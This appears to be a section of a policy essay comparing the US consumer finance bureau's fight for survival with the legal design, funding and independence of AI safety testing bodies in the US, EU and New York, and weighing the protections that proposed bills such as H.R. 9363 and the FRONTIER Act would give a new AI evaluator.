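Another reason for national lenders to want a working federal bureau is that states step in when it withdraws. In 2020, after watching Mulvaney and Kraninger run the bureau, California created a stronger consumer finance regulator with powers modelled on the bureau's. In December 2025 New York's governor signed a law that lets the state's attorney general sue over unfair and abusive business practices as well as deceptive ones. The attorney general, Letitia James, had already sued Capital One in May over the same savings accounts as the federal case the bureau had dropped. In August she sued the company behind the payment network Zelle, after the bureau had dropped its case against that company too.

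A lender that operates in every state may now face different standards in each. Borrowers' protection depends on where they live, and states whose officials have little interest in suing lenders may do nothing.

Even an energetic state cannot do everything the bureau did. Federal law largely bars states from examining national banks, which include most of the country's largest banks. Dodd-Frank lets state attorneys general sue national banks for breaking the bureau's regulations, but not for breaking the act's general ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. They can still sue under state law, as James did, but they lose a basis for suing under federal law each time the bureau repeals a regulation.

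A hostile bureau can also obstruct the states. Paoletta said in his April 2025 memo that states should take on more of the work, but the next month the bureau withdrew its broad 2022 interpretation of their enforcement powers. In October it declared that federal law overrides most state laws on credit reports, which threatens state bans on reporting medical debt. Courts do not have to accept that view, but lenders and credit bureaus can cite it. Rachel Barkow had counted on states to make up for a weak federal regulator, and they have done so in part, but she gave less attention to the possibility that the regulator would work against them.

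### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. This most clearly protects the bureau from further attacks by Congress, because Republicans will lose the bare majority they used to cut its funding cap in 2025. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies' risk of closure was more than 60 percent higher under unified than divided government, because closing an agency by law requires the president and Congress to agree. Republicans would now have to pass their plan to rewrite the bureau's funding and governance in the last weeks of the old Congress.

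The new majorities will also control the committees and have subpoena power. Before the vote, Williams (2026) predicted in *What banks can expect if Democrats sweep Congress* that oversight of bank regulators and administration officials would dominate. House Democrats had already questioned Vought about his cuts in July, as Williams (2026) describes in *Democrats preview tough oversight of CFPB post midterms*. Officials who must explain each dropped case under oath may drop fewer, though Vought was unapologetic when questioned in July.

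Four Democratic senators, including Warren, also want legislation to rebuild the bureau, according to EconoTimes' *Democratic Senators Seek CFPB Revival After Complaint Surge* (2026). They were responding to a Guardian analysis that found complaints had risen against companies whose cases the bureau had abandoned. That finding is suggestive, but it would be stronger evidence if complaints against similar companies had stayed flat. In any case, President Trump can veto a bill, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds needed to override him. They could try to attach money for the bureau to a spending bill he needs, but he could sign the bill and leave the same people in charge of the money.

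Their power over appointments puts them in an awkward position. If the current Senate does not confirm Johnson, the new one can refuse to, much as Republicans refused to confirm any director in 2011. The 2011 refusal weakened the bureau, as Republicans wanted, but a refusal in 2027 would leave Paoletta in charge. The agreement on layoffs also expires on 3 January, the day the new Congress begins, and after that Judge Jackson's injunction will be the only barrier to layoffs.

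## How closely do AI safety bodies resemble the bureau?

The US government's body for testing advanced AI has no statute of its own and no permanent head, and its budget is $10 million a year. Nobody has seriously tried to close it, although Vought nearly closed the bureau, which had far stronger protections. The Biden administration founded the AI body in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

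### Five points of comparison

Two newer bodies look more like the bureau because they oversee companies under a law. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee the largest AI developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

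| | The bureau | US centre | EU AI Office | New York office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Decision of the Commerce Department | Commission decision and the AI Act | State law |
| Source of money | Federal Reserve, up to a cap | Yearly appropriation | EU budget, through the Commission | Fees on developers |
| Rules on the head | Senate confirmation and a five-year term, but the president can dismiss at will | None in law | A Commission official, whom the Commission can reassign | Works under a superintendent whom the governor appoints |
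| Mandatory duties | Many, some very specific | None of its own | Several, with wide discretion over individual cases | A few, including a yearly report |
| Who could sue if work stopped | People and groups who lose a service the law requires | Almost nobody | EU governments and institutions; individuals rarely | Perhaps someone whom a missed duty directly harms |

The AI Office is less secure than the AI Act makes it appear. The act defines the office as a function of the Commission, so the Commission could rename it, split it up or move its staff without changing the law. The legal duties would remain, but they would belong to the Commission as a whole. Dodd-Frank created the bureau by name and gave legal duties to the bureau itself.

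No AI body has a source of money as independent as the bureau's, which is the Federal Reserve. The fees New York charges AI developers come closest, and developers cannot switch to a more lenient regulator and take their fees with them, as banks once could. But they can lobby Congress for a federal law that overrides the state's, a danger the bureau never faced.

The right to sue also varies widely. Under the EU treaties, a member state or the European Parliament can sue the Commission for failing to act, but a member of the public worried about an unexamined model usually cannot. New York's courts can order an official to perform a clear legal duty, such as publishing a report, but they would be much less likely to tell the office how thoroughly to examine a developer. The act leaves lawsuits against developers to the state's attorney general.

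The US Congress has given the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), some general duties on AI standards, but NIST could perform them without the centre. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute resembles the US centre on most of these points, though it has much more money. It is part of a government department, has no statute, and tests models with the developers' agreement.

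### From AI safety to "super intelligence"

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made it federal policy that AI "must be safe and secure" and called for standardised evaluations of AI systems. It gave NIST much of the work but did not create an AI safety institute. The Commerce Department announced one two days later, during Britain's AI Safety Summit, and put it inside NIST, which develops measurement standards and has little power over companies.

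In its first strategy, published in May 2024, the institute reasoned that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. That August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after release, but did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

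President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but the institute remained because the Commerce Department had created it separately. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but also promised that the renamed centre would keep commercial AI secure by national security standards.

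The centre's mission now has a commercial side that a safety regulator would not normally have. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing. The centre is also supposed to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and to help the country dominate international standards. Of the five focus areas listed in slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, two are about spreading American AI at home and abroad, one is about competition with China, and two are about keeping American AI secure.

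But the testing has changed less than the name. The centre's mission statement still includes evaluating models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute worked on the same risks under Biden, and in November 2024 it set up a group of federal agencies to study AI's risks to national security. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attackers.

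The latest name followed the administration's decision to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The change was mostly cosmetic, since NIST's page just has "SI" in place of "AI".

This is redirection, in the sense used for the bureau. Changing the mission was even easier for Lutnick than for Mulvaney, because Mulvaney had to work within the purposes Congress wrote into Dodd-Frank, while Lutnick could write a new purpose for the centre.

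### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon in court. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

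Unlike the bureau in 2017, the centre had no for-cause protection, no fixed term for its head and no Senate vote to slow the White House down. No law limits how long Raman can stay as acting head, because the Vacancies Act covers only posts that require Senate confirmation. He was still in charge in early November.

The White House also took a direct part in running the centre. In April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly with him. The administration then planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

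Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. The story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), calls the centre an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but its independence rested only on custom. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

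The centre could use the money. Its budget is $10 million a year, the same as the first budget listed in the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, from March 2024. In January 2026, the bureau received more than fourteen times that amount for a single quarter. ABC News puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two funding ratios probably use figures from different years, but by either one the centre is very small for its job.

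### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The administration had come to office promising to leave AI developers alone, but it now wanted to see such models before release. According to Executive Gov, the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards so that it could test for dangerous abilities.

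On 5 May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the companies that had agreed to testing by the centre, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre was to test the three companies' models in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed a description of the agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

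Then, on 2 June, the president signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the most important decision to another agency. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), calls for a secret set of tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the military's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

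The order does not mention the centre. It makes the Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security responsible for designing the scheme, and requires them to consult NIST and several White House officials. It provides no new money. Reuters reports that the centre has a role in the resulting framework, but the details are hard to check. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. That month, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about the framework, including which models it covers.

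The order also states that participation is voluntary and that nothing in it authorises a licensing requirement. A commentary in Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have imposed one through the order, because it relies on no existing statute that would allow it. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which were unavailable until July. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only.

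That conclusion comes from a think tank opposed to the administration, and one use of export controls does not prove that every later request was a threat. Still, a developer that had watched Anthropic lose access to its own market would think carefully before refusing. A power this important would normally come with published rules and a way to appeal. The order expressly creates no right enforceable against the government, so companies, consumer groups and the centre's staff could not sue over a failure to follow it in the way the bureau's supporters sued over its statute.

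### A pause in publication

In June Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about it on 26 June. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

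By early December, ABC News's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. NIST's news pages include an entry on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August. According to another NIST list, the centre has also asked for comments, until 22 February 2027, on draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves what a person can do. In October, the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

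Reports on Chinese models are also the easiest to publish. Z.ai lets anyone download its models, so the centre can test them without permission, and a critical report does not harm an American company.

### Where the comparison is weak

The bureau can examine and sue firms against their will. The US centre mostly tests and advises, and it depends on developers for access. ABC News compares it with the federal agency that crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. That agency can buy a car from a dealer, but an unreleased AI model exists only on its developer's computers. Testing could therefore fade without a hostile head of the centre cancelling it, if he or she were slow to renew agreements or if companies lost interest in cooperating.

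This difference matters less in Europe. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information and access to a general-purpose model, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how governments or companies will respond to its use. In New York, developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but the office has no record yet. The bureau's history is probably a better guide to these two bodies than to the centre, because it shows what happens when a regulator has real power over firms that can fight back.

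The second difference is that an AI body may find it even harder to keep its staff than the bureau did. Court orders did not stop the bureau's employees from leaving, and a specialist in testing AI for dangerous abilities can often join a developer for several times a government salary. The centre has already lost people, ABC News reports, and a team this small could lose much of its skill if a handful more left.

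AI bodies also have trouble showing the public what they have achieved. The bureau could point to the money it had won for consumers. If the centre finds a dangerous ability and the developer fixes it before release, there is no victim to compensate and often no public record of the danger. The pause in publication made this worse because it removed the main evidence that the centre was doing useful work.

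Plaintiffs would also be hard to find. The groups that sued over the bureau had relied on its services. The centre's most direct users are AI developers and other federal agencies. For example, it has an agreement to help evaluate AI tools that the government buys. Agencies seldom sue one another, and a developer that has lost a voluntary testing partner has little reason to go to court.

Unlike the bureau in its early years, the US centre for now has defenders in both parties, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. With such backing, the centre may not need the protections that the bureau needed, though that depends on why its supporters back it.

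### Why did the US centre keep its place?

The centre has survived under a president of the other party with almost no legal protection, which counts against the view that such protection decides whether an agency survives. But even at three times the average closure rate in David Lewis's data, an agency would have more than a 75% chance of lasting from January 2025 to December 2026. This estimate is rough because his data exclude research bodies, but it suggests that two years of survival need no special explanation.

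The centre may have survived because it gave up the mission that the new administration disliked. Its new name, Lutnick's remarks and the focus on American competitiveness all fit this explanation. But Britain made a similar change without a hostile new government. In February 2025 the Labour government, seven months into office, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised crime and national security. Ministers may have wanted to please Washington, where the new administration was openly dismissive of AI safety. Even so, the British case shows that a government can redirect such a body while still supporting it and funding it generously.

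Mulvaney redirected the bureau, and seven years later Vought tried to dismantle it. An AI safety body that has adapted to one new head may therefore be secure for only a few years.

The second possible reason is that the centre was useful for national security, though this explains 2026 better than 2025. After Mythos, the administration needed people who knew how to test a powerful model, and few people in government did. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Senator Budd was concerned with the centre's role in finding risks in Chinese models, a reason to support it that has little to do with restraining American companies.

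However, the centre's usefulness did not protect its independence. As its work became more important, the White House became more involved in managing it, the National Security Agency got the power to decide which models were covered, and officials told the centre to stop publishing. If another agency learns to do the tests, the national security argument for testing will no longer be a reason to keep the centre.

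The third reason is that the centre threatened few firms. It cannot fine a company or block a product, and developers can refuse to take part in its testing. Some opponents of regulation prefer it for this reason. In May 2026 the free-market James Madison Institute presented the centre's voluntary testing as an alternative to new legal powers, warning that such powers would become "a tool of political power" for later administrations. When the government did restrict a developer, it used export controls, so the centre did not have to take the blame.

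This third explanation seems the strongest for the period before Mythos. Nobody was losing money because of the centre, so nobody had much reason to spend money getting rid of it, and $10 million was too small a saving to interest people looking for budget cuts. Terry Moe and Eric Patashnik would expect a body like this to have few organised enemies. The explanation also accounts for why the removal of Burns did not turn into an attack on the centre. The administration's quarrel was apparently with his former employer.

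The three explanations are hard to separate with a single case, because a change of mission made the centre both more useful to the administration and less worrying to companies. The test would be clearer if the centre published a finding that delayed a major American developer's product. The pause in June 2026 came before any known test of that kind, just as the results of the centre's work began to matter commercially. It is therefore doubtful that the centre would keep its support if it had the bureau's powers.

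## Which protections would serve a new AI safety body?

Members of both parties in Congress want to give the US centre a law of its own. The main bill, H.R. 9363, would establish it inside NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026. The bill would give the centre no power over companies.

The FRONTIER Act would give a new official that power. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind H.R. 9363, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an under secretary of commerce for AI security would write rules for companies that train the most powerful models. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit. The largest of these would also have to hire a licensed private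 verifier.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on private evaluators, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

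Other proposals differ mainly in how much they would make compulsory. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A Senate bill, S. 3952, would create the centre and give it mostly voluntary tasks, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles instead of a bill. They include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

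Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on that bill by early September beyond its referral to two committees. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Duties, deadlines and someone to enforce them

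The bureau's supporters stopped its closure because the law required specific services and they had lost some of them. H.R. 9363 sets weaker requirements for the centre and gives its supporters almost no services that they could lose.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) lists work that the director "shall" carry out, such as evaluating American and foreign AI systems and setting up a process for voluntary testing agreements. It would also give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the centre and three months to appoint a director, and give the centre 180 days to define which systems it covers.

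Once those dates had passed, the main recurring deadline would be for a yearly report to Congress. The bill sets no number or schedule for the centre's evaluations. A hostile director could do two a year and claim to be obeying the law, and a court would have little basis for ordering more. A duty to test any covered model within 30 days of its developer's request would be much easier to enforce.

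The bill also makes publication optional, and bars the centre from releasing information a developer has supplied unless the developer agrees. Outsiders would therefore have no right to the results and would suffer no legal injury if the testing stopped. Requiring the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation could change that. In 1998 the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue over information they said election law entitled them to see, because not having it was an injury. Researchers or buyers of AI systems might be able to make a similar claim. Congress could add a clause like the one in the Clean Air Act that lets people sue the environmental regulator for failing to carry out a mandatory duty, though anyone suing would still have to show an injury.

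Such duties move some decisions from elected officials to judges and to whoever can afford a lawsuit. They can also tie staff to old problems. An institute required to test every model for knowledge of chemical weapons would have to keep doing so even if its experts thought another danger was now worse. Publication carries a risk that the bureau did not face, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon might help somebody build one. A sensible duty would require the institute to disclose that a test took place and its broad result, but not the method.

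### Money that arrives without a request

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could choose to appropriate nothing. For fiscal 2026, Roll Call reported, Congress provided "up to $10 million", wording that sets a maximum but no minimum.

Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it while members worked out how much the centre needed. A draft of his wider AI bill had included $100 million, according to *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would create the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. Under that wording, a government could leave the centre unfunded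 without breaking the law.

The bureau had a better source of money, but its director had to ask for it. Congress could avoid this weakness by ordering the Treasury to transfer a fixed amount to an AI institute every quarter, whether or not its head requested it. The head could still leave the money unspent, so the law would also have to require a minimum level of activity.

A fixed amount may not suit an AI evaluator for long, because the cost of testing depends on how large the models are and how many companies release them. A fee on developers would grow with the industry. The FRONTIER Act already defines a "very large" developer partly by whether it has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A fee of 0.1 percent of that spending would raise about $3.3 million a year from a company at the threshold, so fees from three such companies would roughly cover the centre's present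 budget.

Either method would deprive Congress of its yearly chance to ask whether the money was well spent. Audits could restore some of that scrutiny, and S. 3952 would require them from the GAO and an inspector general. A fee would also make the institute depend on a handful of companies that could lobby together to reduce the fee. The bureau's experience in 2025 suggests that a bare majority in Congress might be enough to pass such a cut.

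### Boards and successors

A board would give an AI institute less protection than it would have given the bureau in 2010. Since *Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the members of any board that regulates companies, but perhaps not the members of a board that only tests and publishes. A quorum rule could slow down a president who dismisses members, but it could also stop the board's work.

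Delay would matter more for an evaluator than for most regulators. Under the June 2026 executive order, the government may get as little as a month with a new model before other partners receive it. A board short of members could miss that period entirely. Voters would also find it harder to know whom to blame under a board. A single director with a separate scientific panel, free to publish its disagreements, would work faster and keep some of a board's benefits.

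Under both H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint a single head. This also affects succession. Leandra English lost in court largely because Dodd-Frank named the deputy as acting director without excluding the Vacancies Act. Congress could now write that the deputy serves "notwithstanding" that act and that nobody else may. But the Vacancies Act applies only to posts that need Senate confirmation, and neither of these would, so the Secretary could fill a vacancy immediately.

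To slow this down, the law would have to limit the Secretary's choice, for example to career scientists who had worked at the institute for two years. It should also stop an acting head from holding another government job or choosing the next deputy, because both happened at the bureau. H.R. 9363 requires only that the director have suitable experience.

These limits would leave a new government working with its predecessor's people, perhaps for months, which is what Brett Kavanaugh disliked about the bureau. They might also fail if a president could dismiss one deputy after another until he reached someone he liked. Still, they suit an evaluator better than they suited the bureau. Judging whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen is mostly technical work that a career scientist could reasonably supervise, while choosing which lenders to sue is largely political.

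### Verifiers and state governments

David Noll wanted Congress to divide programs among several bodies. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this for AI called regulatory markets. The government would set the results it wanted and license private firms to achieve them, and developers would have to hire one of those firms.

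The FRONTIER Act uses a similar design. Its licensed verifiers could see the largest developers' records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' audit reports and could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

This may be the most useful protection in any of the bills, because many of the duties fall on companies instead of an agency. If a hostile under secretary stopped work, developers would still have to publish their plans and pay for audits, and a state could take them to court if they refused. But the under secretary would also license the verifiers, and could ruin verification by licensing nobody or only lenient firms. And only the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model.

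In Anthropic's draft, the evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". The government could block a dangerous model only by convincing a federal court, which would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. A hostile official would have less to sabotage under this design, but a committed one would also have much less power to act. The court's role is easier to understand given that the department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

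Private verifiers do not answer to voters, and the companies they check pay their fees. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, goes further, arguing that the government must approve any private assurers and keep the authority to act when they fail.

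State laws are the other backup. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, California had by September 2026 enacted one law under which a state agency will designate verification organisations for new frontier models, and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state laws on catastrophic AI risk, including New York's RAISE Act. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, supports a single federal law because a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Another objection is democratic, since a large state can in effect set rules for developers and users in other states, whose voters never chose them.

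New York could take up cases that the bureau dropped. If Congress overrides state AI laws and a later government weakens the federal office, states would largely lose that option. ARI would therefore let Congress override state law only where a strong federal program addresses the same issues. Congress could also make the states' powers return automatically if the federal body missed its deadlines.

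### Users who would miss the work

H.R. 9363 would make the centre useful to security officials and developers. Its director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. No government could regulate a company using information that the company had given the centre. These provisions should bring the centre more cooperation, and perhaps more allies in Washington, but probably no one who would sue to protect it.

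A purchasing rule might give the institute users with more to lose. If federal agencies could buy only AI systems that the institute had tested, companies would start losing sales soon after testing stopped. Mortgage lenders defended the bureau's existing rules for a similar reason. Licensed verifiers would also stand to lose their business if Congress repealed the FRONTIER Act, much as power companies stood to lose their pollution permits.

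These users might defend the institute's existence without caring how strict it was. A developer that needs a test before it can sell will want a quick and predictable one. Rachel Barkow worried about capture even in an industry with thousands of lenders. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an institute that upset two of them might lose half its support.

### A mandate that both parties accept

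The committee's 29 to 0 vote shows that a narrow mandate can win broad agreement. H.R. 9363 is about national and economic security, and it expressly gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Members added work on autonomous AI systems and on AI that does AI research. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed adding child safety assessments, then withdrew the amendment.

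The FRONTIER Act, which does include regulatory powers, has three sponsors from each party but may still have a harder time. In March 2026 the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", IAPP noted, although the administration has since become more willing to oversee advanced models.

The bureau took the opposite path. Congress gave it strong powers in a nearly party-line vote, and opponents attacked those powers for the next fifteen years. Its supporters could have waited for a bill that both parties liked, but they might have ended up with no bureau. A narrow mandate is easy to defend because both parties have agreed to it. But it leaves some people unprotected, and the parties may agree on the word "security" while disagreeing about what the institute should do when an American company's product fails a test. It would probably be safer to define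 an AI evaluator's mandate by task, such as measuring dangerous abilities and reporting them, than by a list of the dangers that worried Congress in a particular year.

### Illustration: a hostile head's first 60 days

Suppose a US institute employs 200 people to test AI models, and a new president appoints a head who wants to stop the work. Federal employees normally get 60 days' notice of a layoff, or 30 if the government's personnel office agrees. If the head needs a week to prepare, as the bureau's leadership did in 2025, the first employees would leave on day 67, or on day 37 with the shorter notice.

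| What the head could lawfully do by day 60 | Executive order | Statute with yearly appropriations | Statute with specific duties and automatic money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the institute | Yes, if the president revokes the order | No | No |
| Stop testing | Yes, on day 1 | Mostly, if the law sets no number or date | Only tests the law does not require |
| Lay off staff | All 200 | Nearly all | Down to the number the duties need |
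| Cancel contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a duty depends on them |
| Keep money from the work | Yes, by moving it elsewhere in the department | For a while, with the president's help | Only by leaving it unspent |
| Face a lawsuit over the stopped work | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Likely, if a duty has already come due |

If only an executive order established the institute, it could be gone on day 37. Laid-off staff could appeal to the federal labour boards about their own jobs, but no law would require anyone to do the testing.

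An ordinary statute would keep the institute in existence, but perhaps with only a director, an assistant and a website. The president could also ask Congress to cancel the institute's appropriation. A 1974 law lets him withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides, which would take up most of the 60 days. In an early ruling on foreign aid, the Supreme Court indicated in September 2025 that private groups probably cannot sue to get such money released.

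The third version depends heavily on how Congress writes the duties. In April 2025, the bureau's leaders decided they could meet its duties with about 10 percent of the staff. Their 2026 plan raised that to 47 percent. At the institute, those shares would leave 20 or 94 people. A duty to report yearly would not help, because the report might not be due for months. But if the institute had to test a model within 30 days of a request, a developer that applied on day 1 could go to court on day 31, six days before the first employees left. A duty to publish results every month would give researchers a similar chance to sue, and they would probably be more willing than a developer to do so.

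None of the three versions would stop people from resigning. The bureau lost about 29 percent of its staff in eleven months while court orders blocked mass layoffs. At that rate the institute would lose about ten people in 60 days, which could be the whole team that tests for biological weapons. AI specialists would probably leave faster. H.R. 9363 would let the centre pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns, which might persuade some to stay. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too.

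### Should an AI mission be hard to change?

Strong protection is harder to justify for AI than for consumer finance. A mortgage works much as it did in 2010, so a duty that Congress wrote then still makes sense. In AI, it took the government only about a year and a half to go from promising to leave developers alone to wanting to see their models before release. If Congress had fixed an institute's duties in 2023, it might have committed the institute to the wrong tests. Protection would also obstruct a new president with honest reasons for changing the institute as much as a hostile one, even if its methods turned out to be poor or its staff grew too close to one company.

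Protections can also attract opponents. The two Supreme Court cases that most threatened the bureau challenged its director's job protection and its funding, both of which Congress had designed to keep it safe. The US centre has almost no protection, and nobody has mounted a comparable campaign against it.

The bureau's structure gave its opponents good arguments, but it probably did not create most of those opponents. Lenders disliked the bureau because it cost them money. Congress controlled the Consumer Product Safety Commission's budget, and that did not protect the commission either. The centre has had an easier time mainly because it threatens few companies. A body with the powers in the FRONTIER Act should expect opponents even if Congress votes on its budget every year.

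The need to adapt is a stronger objection, and it should affect which parts of the law are hard to change. Congress could fix the institute's existence, funding and duty to publish, and leave the choice of tests to its staff. The FRONTIER Act gets part of this wrong. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the under secretary could raise that threshold by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower it. The under secretary could exempt some developers without Congress, subject to public comment and the bill's aim of covering those that pose catastrophic risks. But if smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

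Rigid laws can protect weak rules as well as strong ones. Anthropic's draft would override many state laws but would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI told Hashim that a law overriding the states should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

H.R. 9363 deals with change by expiring five years after it becomes law. This seems at odds with Obernolte's aim, reported by the technology news site MeriTalk, of making the centre's work permanent. An expiry date makes Congress ask whether the centre is still worth having, which is reasonable in such a fast-moving field. But it also makes the centre easier to end than the bureau, whose opponents needed both houses to pass a repeal, because 41 senators could end the centre's legal mandate by filibustering its renewal. Congress could instead require an independent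 review and a vote on amendments every few years, and keep the existing law in force if the vote failed.
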